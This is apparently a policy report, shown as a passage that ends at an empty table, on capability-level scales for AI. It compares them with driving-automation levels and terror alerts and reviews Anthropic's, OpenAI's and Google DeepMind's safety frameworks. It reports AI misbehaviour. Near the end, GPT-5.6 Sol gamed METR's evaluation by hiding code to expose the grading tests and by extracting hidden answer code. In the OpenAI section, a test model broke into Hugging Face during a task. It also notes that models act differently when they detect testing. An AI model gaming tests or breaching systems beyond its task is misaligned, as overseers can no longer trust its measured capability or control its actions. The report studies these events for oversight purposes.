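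A difference between two policies also doesn't prove a misunderstanding. A company that bans threats but doesn't mention trolling may know what trolling is and have decided to tolerate it. Stability AI was the only developer in the comparison to ban non-consensual nudity explicitly, probably because it makes image generators and most of the others mainly sold text generators. The comparison also left out safety frameworks, where companies define their capability thresholds, so it is only indirect evidence about levels.

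In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) present a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) database built from lists of AI risks in academic papers and reports. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. They give the example of "privacy", which can refer either to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. A company could fix the first problem and do nothing about the second. Of the documents, 27 never define the type of AI they are about. The average list covers only 8 of the repository's 24 kinds of risk, so a company that works through one list may never consider most of the other kinds.

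Both projects propose a shared classification as the remedy. Specialists can use one to translate between vocabularies. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that researchers at MIT and CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, have mapped over 1,000 governance documents to common categories. Slattery and colleagues have not tested the repository with independent users, so it is unknown whether other people would classify a new risk the same way. These classifications also sort risks only by kind, not by how capable a system is or how likely the harm is, so their success wouldn't prove that an ordered scale works.

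### Would the argument move on to evidence?

Even if everybody adopted a scale, the history of "AGI" suggests that they would still argue about words. In 2023, researchers at Microsoft claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early version of GPT-4. According to Aguilera Briones, people largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* takes the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many mental tasks, and checks it against six approaches to defining the term:

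| What the approach looks at | Is the claim correct? |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes |
| Levels of performance and generality, as in Levels of AGI | No |
| A profile from tests based on human psychology | No |
| How efficiently a system learns new skills | No |
| Replacement of human workers | Unclear without data on jobs |
| None, because the term doesn't suit a yes-or-no verdict | No answer |

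Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so another reader might fill in the table differently. But more test results wouldn't make the rows agree, because the rows measure different things. Choosing between the rows means deciding what matters about intelligence, which is partly a value judgment.

A scale helps somewhat. Someone who calls a system "Competent" and cites Levels of AGI tells you more than someone who calls it "AGI". But critics can reject the scale itself, particularly when its owner has a stake in how systems are rated. Levels of AGI, for example, comes from Google DeepMind, which is trying to build AGI. Aguilera Briones therefore recommends asking who wrote a definition, who certifies that a system meets it, and who may revise it. People who accept the scale could also still disagree about its terms, such as "most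 tasks".

### The six levels of driving automation

The most cited precedent is SAE International's scale for cars. The table follows the summaries in *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) and *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021), both from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
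|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Drives |
| 1 | Steers, or controls speed and distance | Does the rest of the driving and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed and distance together | Watches the road constantly and does the rest |
| 3 | Does all the driving, in certain conditions | Stands by to take over on request |
| 4 | Does all the driving, in certain conditions | Nothing while those conditions hold |
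| 5 | Does all the driving, in all conditions | Nothing |

The American road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, used its own scale until 2016, when it adopted SAE's. Since 2021 it has required companies to report certain crashes, with different criteria for Level 2 systems than for Levels 3 to 5.

Among specialists, the scale has done much of what supporters want AI levels to do. An engineer in Germany and an official in California can both say "Level 3" and mean that the car drives while a person waits to take over. *Trust in automated vehicles* places the critical line between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 and below, the person is always formally driving and bears full responsibility, even when the car is steering. A regulator can set different rules for each side of that line without listing every product.

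The numbers are easy to misread, though. Going from Level 1 to Level 2 adds a task, but going from 2 to 3 changes who watches the road, going from 3 to 4 changes who deals with a failure, and going from 4 to 5 removes the limits on where and when the system works. A higher number therefore doesn't always mean a more impressive machine. A shuttle that stays in one city centre and never exceeds 25 miles per hour can be Level 4, while a car that steers itself along motorways across a continent is only Level 2 if somebody has to watch the road. Companies don't have to go through the levels in order, either. Waymo runs Level 4 taxis and never sold a Level 3 car.

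Streetsblog's *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (2021), an opinion piece, says that the levels apply to features, not whole vehicles. A car might have a Level 4 feature for motorways and need a driver everywhere else. The article also criticises a study that tested drivers' knowledge with a question about "self-driving" vehicles, a term SAE's standard prohibits because people use it for anything from Level 1 to Level 5. If researchers who study the levels don't use the standard's vocabulary, politicians and journalists probably won't either.

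### What drivers believe

Research suggests that laypeople divide driving automation into fewer, broader categories than SAE's six levels. In *Constructing a mental model of automation levels*, 25 people sorted cards about driving automation into groups, and the analysis produced three levels. In *Levels of driving automation from a user's perspective*, 247 people rated how automated 20 driving functions were on a seven-point scale, and researchers then looked for functions with similar patterns of ratings. Broader categories matter most if they merge Levels 2 and 3, because someone who confuses those two may stop watching the road, whereas someone who confuses Levels 4 and 5 may end up stranded.

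Brand names also affect how drivers understand these systems. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) describes a nationally representative telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers that IIHS ran in 2018. Each driver heard two of five product names, chosen at random, without the carmaker's name or any description, and said which activities would be safe while the system was running. All five systems were Level 2 and required the driver to pay attention.

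When the name was Tesla's Autopilot, 48% of survey respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. For the other names (Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist), the figure was 33% or lower. Six percent thought they could safely nap with Autopilot on, compared with 3% for the others. Autopilot had the highest figure for every activity in the survey.

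Because the researchers randomly assigned the names each driver heard, this is good evidence that a name can change what people believe. It is weaker evidence about levels, because nobody told the drivers that the systems were Level 2. They might have been more careful if they had known, or the number might have meant nothing to them. The scale did help the researchers compare the names, because the five products they chose were all at the same level and so needed similar amounts of supervision.

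Regular users have had more chance to learn what their cars can do. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, surveyed about 200 users of each of three Level 2 systems:

| System | Users in the survey | Comfortable treating it as self-driving |
|---|---|---|
| General Motors Super Cruise | 200 | 53% |
| Tesla Autopilot | 202 | 42% |
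| Nissan/Infiniti ProPILOT Assist | 202 | 12% |

Names can't explain all of this, because "Super Cruise" misled fewer people than "Autopilot" in the telephone survey. Design may be part of the explanation. According to IIHS, Super Cruise monitors the driver's eyes with a camera and, unlike the other systems, doesn't warn drivers who take their hands off the wheel. Mueller and colleagues also caution that the three groups of owners differ, so the survey can't isolate the effect of the technology. Still, three systems at the same level produced answers ranging from 12% to 53%, so a regulator who knows only the level can't predict how people will behave.

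Explaining the technology helps up to a point. IIHS gave half of 80 volunteers a short introduction to the icons on a Mercedes dashboard, then showed all of them videos of the dashboard and asked what the car's driving aids were doing. Most untrained volunteers struggled to identify when the car had stopped steering itself, whereas many trained ones got it right. But even the trained volunteers often couldn't explain why it had stopped. Most people in both groups were confused when the system failed to detect a vehicle ahead because it was still out of range. The training had taught volunteers what the icons meant but not where the system would fail, and an official who has memorised the definitions on an AI scale could have the same gap in their knowledge.

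*Exploring the mechanism of crashes with automated vehicles using statistical modeling approaches* observes that carmakers and authorities have adopted SAE's definitions but owners haven't fully done so, citing a 2016 crash in which a Tesla driver relied too much on Autopilot. PAVE's *A User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes* reports widespread confusion in public discussion, which it attributes to the engineering perspective behind the levels. It suggests keeping the levels for engineers and giving everyone else a separate set of categories based on how people use the vehicle.

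### Colours without instructions

The American terror alert scale was aimed at the public from the start. In March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks, the government introduced five colours, from green for a low risk of attack through blue, yellow and orange to red for a severe risk. Federal agencies had protective measures to take at each colour, but members of the public were mostly given the obvious advice to be vigilant.

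The national level never went below yellow. It reached red once, in August 2006, and only for flights from Britain. A shopkeeper in Nebraska who heard that the level had risen from yellow to orange learned that officials were more worried, but not about what, whether the threat involved Nebraska, or what to do differently.

The US government abandoned its colour-coded terrorism alerts in 2011. The replacement system still had two alert levels, but each alert was meant to describe the threat, recommend what people should do, and expire on a stated date.

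Announcing that "AI has reached level 4" would have the same fault as the colours. A parent, a bank and a hospital would need different advice, and the number would give them none. The comparison is imperfect because the government couldn't publish the intelligence behind a change of colour, whereas AI developers can publish test results. The alert scale also wasn't an experiment, and people might have ignored it even with better instructions. But its five clearly ordered levels weren't enough to make it useful to the public.

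### One number or several

Driving is a single activity, whereas a general-purpose AI model does thousands of things, some much better than others. A single level is therefore likely to mislead people more about AI than about cars. Morris acknowledges that models rated Emerging overall reached the Expert level on some narrow tasks. A minister told that a system is on the first of five levels might reasonably conclude that it can't do anything an expert can. If the system were rated Expert, the same minister might trust it to detect when a task is beyond its abilities.

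Numbering the levels also makes progress look steady. The step from level 1 to level 2 looks the same size as the step from 2 to 3, but the two steps may not take the same time or add the same danger.

Supporters have a good reply, which is to publish a profile with a separate rating for each domain. The OECD's nine indicators and the ten areas of Hendrycks and colleagues already allow this. Suppose that two models have these ratings on a five-level scale:

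| Domain | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 3 | 4 |
| Finding flaws in software | 3 | 5 |
| Planning | 3 | 4 |
| Biology | 3 | 1 |
| Remembering earlier work | 3 | 1 |
| **Average** | **3** | **3** |

The models look equivalent if only their averages are compared. The profile immediately shows that Model B is a much greater concern for anyone responsible for a computer network, while Model A is a greater concern for someone worried about biological weapons.

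Profiles also have drawbacks. If drivers reduce six levels of driving automation to three, few people will remember nine domains with five levels each. Journalists will probably report the average or the most frightening rating. Somebody also has to choose the domains, and a broad domain can hide unevenness just as a single level does. A model rated 3 for biology might have excellent textbook knowledge but give useless laboratory advice. The domains could be split further, but eventually the profile becomes a list of test results, which would suit a regulator with technical staff but be little use to a voter.

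Officials who write or enforce rules probably need the profile and the evidence behind it, while the public needs a plain statement of what a system can't be trusted to do, much as a driver needs to be told to watch the road.

A fairly cheap survey experiment could test whether this is right. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* suggests varying the definition of AI given to survey participants, and researchers could do the same with levels. They could describe the same model to a few hundred legislative staff, adding an overall level for one group, a profile for another and nothing for the rest. Everyone would answer the same questions about what the model can do, where it is likely to fail, and which duties should apply to its developer. The researchers could check the answers about capabilities and failures against the model's test results, and see whether the staff given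 levels agreed more about the developer's duties.

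## What happened when AI companies tied safeguards to capability levels?

AI companies have been trying out trigger scales since September 2023, when Anthropic published the first safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it does when it finds them. Eleven other developers have since published their own. No law required the first frameworks. Each company chose its own thresholds, tested its own models and changed the rules when it saw fit, so the results are evidence about self-regulation as well as capability levels.

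Capability levels led companies to build safeguards and, in 2026, to stop some work on a powerful model. But companies also rewrote their thresholds as their models approached them.

### If-then commitments

Most of the frameworks rest on if-then commitments, in which a company promises certain safeguards if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. For example, a company might worry that a chatbot could coach a science graduate through making a weapon. It defines that ability as a threshold and chooses tests that should give a warning before any model reaches it. It lists the safeguards it will need, such as filters that block dangerous answers and security to stop thieves copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also has to decide what to do if a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready, and the strictest option is to stop training or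 releasing the model.

The commitment is appealing because people can agree on it without agreeing about the future. Promising to guard such a chatbot gives a plan to people who expect it next year and requires little of people who think it is decades away. In the post announcing version 3 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) describes the original aim as handling risks that didn't yet exist but could emerge quickly.

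The table below compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (last revised in April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version). Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

| Company | What it grades | Example threshold | What reaching it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with chemical and biological weapons; potential for sabotage by AI; automation of research | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | "ASL-3" protections: filters, checks on trusted users, searches for ways round the filters, and security for the weights |
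| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, each rated High or Critical | Critical in cybersecurity: the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research | The model gives people with modest resources enough help with such weapons to add to the expected harm on a severe scale | Security against theft, and an internal body's approval of the safety argument before general release |

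Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds below its capability levels, so that a test result can prompt a response before a model reaches the level itself.

The companies' scales don't match, so a regulator who hears that one model is "ASL-3" and another is "High" can't tell which is more dangerous. OpenAI gave its first Critical rating to a model for its hacking ability, while Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic removed its references to cyber operations in February 2026 without giving a reason, and suggests that the company may no longer expect such attacks to be catastrophic.

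### Anthropic's levels from 2023 to 2025

The original policy defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, because nobody knew what safeguards such capable models would need. Anthropic hoped the levels would push its staff to finish safeguards on time, encourage rivals to adopt similar policies, and give governments an agreed moment to act. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections.

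After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and admitted several shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, so they may have understated what it could do. The policy also called for tests that would give a warning well before a model reached the threshold, but the tests in one domain weren't designed to establish this safety margin. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models appreciably less safe. It promised to track the gaps in elicitation and extended the testing deadline from three months to six.

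The longer deadline may have been sensible, since rushed tests are often bad. But the company doubled the deadline after missing it, which few regulated companies can do.

The levels had their first serious consequence in May 2025, when Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4, its most capable model at the time. Anthropic did so because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for biological weapons, though it had not confirmed this. The safeguards included classifiers, which are separate AI models that check users' requests and the main model's answers and block dangerous content.

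Anthropic says that it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with ASL-3, and that some other companies have since adopted similar ones. This is the best evidence that a trigger scale can change what a company builds, but it is Anthropic's own account of its motives, and a developer already worried about biological weapons might have built the classifiers anyway. Still, the written standard gave staff a definite target, and launching without the classifiers would have been an obvious breach.

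Eight days before the launch, Anthropic also changed the security standard it had to meet by then. It amended a footnote on which thieves ASL-3 security had to stop. The earlier text excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. The new text excluded any insider who was either sophisticated or compromised by a state. Anthropic called the revision minor. The change may have been realistic, but outsiders could not tell whether the company made it because it had learned something about security or because it had run out of time.

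### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

By early 2026, doubt about whether models had passed thresholds had become routine. Anthropic wrote that capability levels were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models had approached some thresholds, but it couldn't confidently say whether they had passed them.

Biology is Anthropic's main example of what it calls the "zone of ambiguity". The models passed most of the tests that Anthropic could run quickly, so it could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such trials ended. These doubts were enough for Anthropic to add safeguards, but it found them much less useful for persuading governments or competitors to do the same.

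The threshold for automating AI research had the same problem. Anthropic's policy set it at a model that could do everything an entry-level researcher at the company does. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not yet reached this next threshold, but that ruling it out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgement than the company liked. Version 3.0 of the policy, published two weeks later, no longer included the threshold.

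The table shows the main changes, most of which Williams and Freund describe.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Anthropic would pause, with an exception in a footnote | No general promise to pause |
| Future levels | Safeguards specified for two levels ahead | Safeguards specified for the next level only |
| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Still required |
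| Security against theft by governments | A commitment by Anthropic | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| AI research | One threshold for entry-level work and a higher one for dramatic acceleration | Only the higher one |
| Public reporting | Mostly model by model | Risk Reports every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals |

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. The ambiguity had weakened the public case for action, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a company acting alone would struggle to meet the higher levels. On the last point, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable governments currently impossible. Anthropic could have made compliance easy by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

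Anthropic also describes a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the developer that stopped can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this hasn't happened yet, but it dropped the promise because it thought the situation likely enough to prepare for.

A further reason, and a more important one for anyone writing a law, is that, as Williams and Freund explain, the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a high level. Declaring it would have committed the company to very expensive safeguards or a pause. The tests left room for judgement, and Anthropic's own employees made that judgement.

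### The critics and the reply

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, mainly because dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a costly signal that the danger was real. It won't attract the same attention if Anthropic reports that the risk is too high but justifies the release. They worry, too, that other companies, many of which copied Anthropic's original policy, will drop the pause without adding the new reports.

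Some people felt misled about Anthropic's promise to pause, which many readers had taken as binding. Williams and Freund say the company failed to correct them. The exception in the footnote originally applied only to an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy widened it to cover any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, so the promise had been conditional for well over a year before Anthropic dropped it.

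Anthropic replies that it can still pause whenever it sees fit, and it added a sentence saying so in April 2026. It also promises to delay development as needed if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. That promise would rarely apply, because Anthropic would rarely have clear evidence about its competitors' unreleased models.

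Williams and Freund came to a more favourable view. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think a company should admit what it won't do rather than maintain a promise it expects to break. They value the Risk Reports, which cover some models the company uses only internally. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

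One of Anthropic's Roadmap goals was to build, by January 2027, an internal method that could find ways round its filters as well as the outside hackers it pays to do so. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system, compared the results with those of its paid programmes, and marked the goal complete on 6 October 2026. Finishing nearly three months early is a good result if the comparison was fair, but Anthropic both designed and assessed the comparison.

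Anthropic also issued four more versions of the policy between April and July 2026. Some of the changes strengthened oversight. One gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, the power to request outside reviews. Other changes altered the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists thresholds for AI research and novel weapons that were updated since the previous report.

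### A threshold that Anthropic says it has met

The threshold for AI research had its first real test in November 2026. A company meets it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI could double the pace of AI progress.

Anthropic defines doubling as making two years' normal progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much compute and make their algorithms three times as efficient, so the effective scale of training grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Two such years multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so progress has doubled if the scale grows 81-fold in one year. Anthropic compares progress with both the expected pace and the fastest sustained pace seen without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

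In its August report, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of 2. The non-profit evaluator METR saw the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from its figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

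METR carried out that review as part of an 11-week study of Anthropic's research from inside the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval extends well below and above 2, so the estimate doesn't show whether Anthropic had met the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read her colleagues' report and thought Anthropic had met it.

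Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. The policy allows this because it covers doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had published a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and it did not consider that model to have met the threshold.

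Acting on a forecast is reasonable here, since benchmarks can detect faster research only after it has happened. But outsiders can't check the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster.

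Meeting the threshold triggered very little. At this level, the policy lists plans for ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of AI development, tests of Claude's behaviour, and better attacks on Anthropic's own filters. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April, and in October it declared its goal on filters complete. According to a footnote, the list summarises existing plans and adds no new ones. The more demanding measures, such as a strong argument that even malicious employees couldn't cause a catastrophe, are recommendations to the industry that Anthropic doesn't promise to follow alone. For AI research, the threshold now works more like a descriptive scale than a trigger scale.

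Crossing the threshold may have been easier to admit because it had few consequences for Anthropic. The company may also have disclosed it because companies selling shares can face legal penalties for misleading investors. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

Anthropic then slowed down in ways that the published plan for this threshold didn't specify. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay announcing a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. He also introduced a 14-day wait before any new frontier model may help to improve future ones, though the Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* says the same essay recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic used the training delay to move staff to security and to fix over 18,000 flaws in its internal systems. The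 threshold may have contributed to these decisions, but Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September.

### OpenAI's High and Critical

OpenAI's levels had more visible effects. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, as its first High model in cybersecurity. According to the model's system card, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached High but couldn't rule it out. The company had taken the same approach to biology in 2025. OpenAI still released GPT-5.3-Codex, but the High level meant that it monitored use automatically and reserved some advanced functions for security professionals who had verified their identity.

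OpenAI's Critical level affected work inside the company before OpenAI had decided whether a model had reached it. On 7 August, OpenAI said that, based on a preliminary assessment, it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was then unreleased. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, including isolated test environments and limits on the model's access to networks and tools.

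The timing makes it hard to know how much the level influenced OpenAI's response. In July a different unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while attempting a task. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites both that incident and Astra as reasons for new safeguards. By then OpenAI had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and was holding back its largest planned run. The break-in alone might have led to much of this. The restrictions on Astra are better evidence of the level's influence, because Astra had no part in the break-in.

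According to Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, staff couldn't resume paused work until it met the new requirements, however long that took (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). OpenAI also began monitoring its models more closely, using classifiers that pass suspicious activity to automated investigators, with the aim of raising an alert within 30 minutes (Infosecurity Magazine, *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead at about 20% of computing power, a substantial share for a company short of chips.

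On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them. OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. The Critical rating therefore led to a delay, tighter security and a restricted version, but it didn't prevent a release.

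Meanwhile, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework in August, as its models approached or crossed thresholds, some of which dated from 2023. OpenAI rated Astra Critical two weeks later, so it didn't use the rewrite to avoid the label. The Hugging Face break-in gave it a good reason to change the rules, because the harm came from a model still in testing, while the High level mainly covers release. But like Anthropic, OpenAI was revising its thresholds just as they began to constrain it.

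### How outsiders score the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The work was done for SaferAI, a non-profit. The paper gives a score, supporting quotations and reasoning for each company on each criterion, so a reader can check all 780 judgements.

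Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company adopting the industry's best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Area | Median | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
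| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. The results in the second column are harder to excuse, because at least one AI company had already made each of those commitments. The gap is widest in governance, where improvement requires no scientific breakthrough. For example, seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

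Every company's framework was weak on thresholds, scoring below 25% for defining how much risk the company would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any way to measure them. Most also avoided firm commitments on major decisions, saying for instance that the company "may consider" a pause. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful to a company improving its own methods than to an outsider trying to hold it to account.

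These scores rate documents, and a company could ignore an excellent framework or behave well despite a vague one. The criteria mostly reward having commitments rather than their quality, and other assessors might score the same text differently. SaferAI also helped develop the standard it applied. Anthropic earned its top score before version 3.0, so the ranking did not show which commitments would last.

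Scores may matter more as laws start to refer to frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. A company can try to avoid fines by keeping its promises or by making vaguer ones.

### Lessons for a regulator

Capability levels had the most effect when the company had described the safeguards in detail and knew how to build them. Anthropic had done this for ASL-3, which it put into force. It never properly defined ASL-4 and eventually gave up trying. A legislature would have the same difficulty with a distant tier. If it requires "adequate safeguards" for models that nobody has built, the companies will decide what is adequate. The legislature could instead define the next tier fully and schedule a review before models are likely to reach the tier after that.

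A rule also has to cover uncertain cases, which were the norm. Anthropic in 2025 and OpenAI in February and August 2026 took precautions because they couldn't rule out that a model had reached a given capability level. A law that applied only to proven capabilities would have required none of those precautions, while a law that applied unless the developer could show its model was below the threshold would have required all of them. The second law would place some models in too high a tier, because developers can no longer use quick biology tests to show that a frontier model is below the threshold. That is tolerable if the law requires developers to run a filter, but much harder to defend if it requires them to withhold the model.

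Large steps between tiers discourage honesty. When one test result decides whether a company carries on as normal or halts, the company has a strong incentive to keep testing until it gets a different result. Anthropic suggests that earlier thresholds for AI research, which would be easier to measure and carry lighter duties, might be sensible. A law could do the same, perhaps starting with a duty to notify the regulator, so that a company has less to lose by admitting it has reached a threshold.

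Somebody must be able to revise thresholds, because some of the original ones were unworkable. But it is a problem if a company can redefine a threshold when its own model is close to it. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification. They argue that outsiders need a record of changes, with reasons, to tell whether a change improves a commitment or weakens it. Anthropic publishes dated revisions but hasn't explained all of them. A regulator could require companies to explain each change, and could hold any model already in testing to the old threshold.

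Amodei now wants regulators, not companies, to make some of these decisions. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the proposals in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, include compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and regulators who can block a model's release or even its internal use. METR saw Anthropic's confidential evidence and publicly disagreed about the threshold, but it could not compel the company to act. A regulator with the same access could impose the safeguards without publishing the evidence.

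## Can a model be placed in a level reliably?

A model far from a threshold is easy to place. For example, any sensible test would show that a spam filter can't plan a cyberattack. Near a threshold, the result often depends on details of the test that the threshold doesn't specify. On two occasions in 2026, testers published very different scores for the same model on the same tasks. If a legal threshold had fallen between those scores, the model's tier would have depended on which score was used.

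### From a sentence to a score

Suppose a threshold covers any model that "significantly helps a novice make a weapon". Someone has to decide who counts as a novice, how much help is significant, and which weapons matter. They then choose tasks that stand in for making the weapon, because volunteers can't be allowed to make a real one. They run the model on those tasks, mark the results, pick a score as the cut-off, and decide what to do about a model that scores near it.

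Each step in assessing a model can change the level it is placed in. Suppose novices complete 10% of a set of practice laboratory tasks with a search engine and 20% with the model. The model has doubled their success rate, but they still fail four times out of five. An official can't tell from the word "significantly" which of these facts to go by.

*Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applies two ideas from social science, validity and reliability, to the first version of Anthropic's policy. Nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly, so assessors use test results and other evidence to infer a model's AI Safety Level, which serves as an ordered stand-in for the risk. The levels are valid if they reflect the real risk, and reliable if different assessors reach the same level. A scheme can be reliable without being valid. For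 example, a multiple-choice virology exam gives much the same mark whoever runs it, but the mark may be weak evidence of whether the model could help someone in a laboratory. A laboratory trial, like the one Anthropic supported, measures something closer to the harm.

A model's level can also depend on which subject is tested. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many tests into one number. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering alone, Astra scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. A legal threshold of 165 would catch only Astra if it used the overall scores, and only Fable 5.1 if it used the software engineering scores.

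Testers also need good elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that a frontier model's capabilities depend on the prompt, the tools connected to it and the other software it works with. A low score may therefore mean that the model is weak or that the tester didn't try hard enough. Models can also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

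### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheating problem

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The test has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

In June 2026 METR reported that it had caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software (METR, 2026). In one task the model hid code in its draft submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark it. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways. The last column applies an imaginary law that requires a licence for any model with a horizon over 50 hours.

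| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
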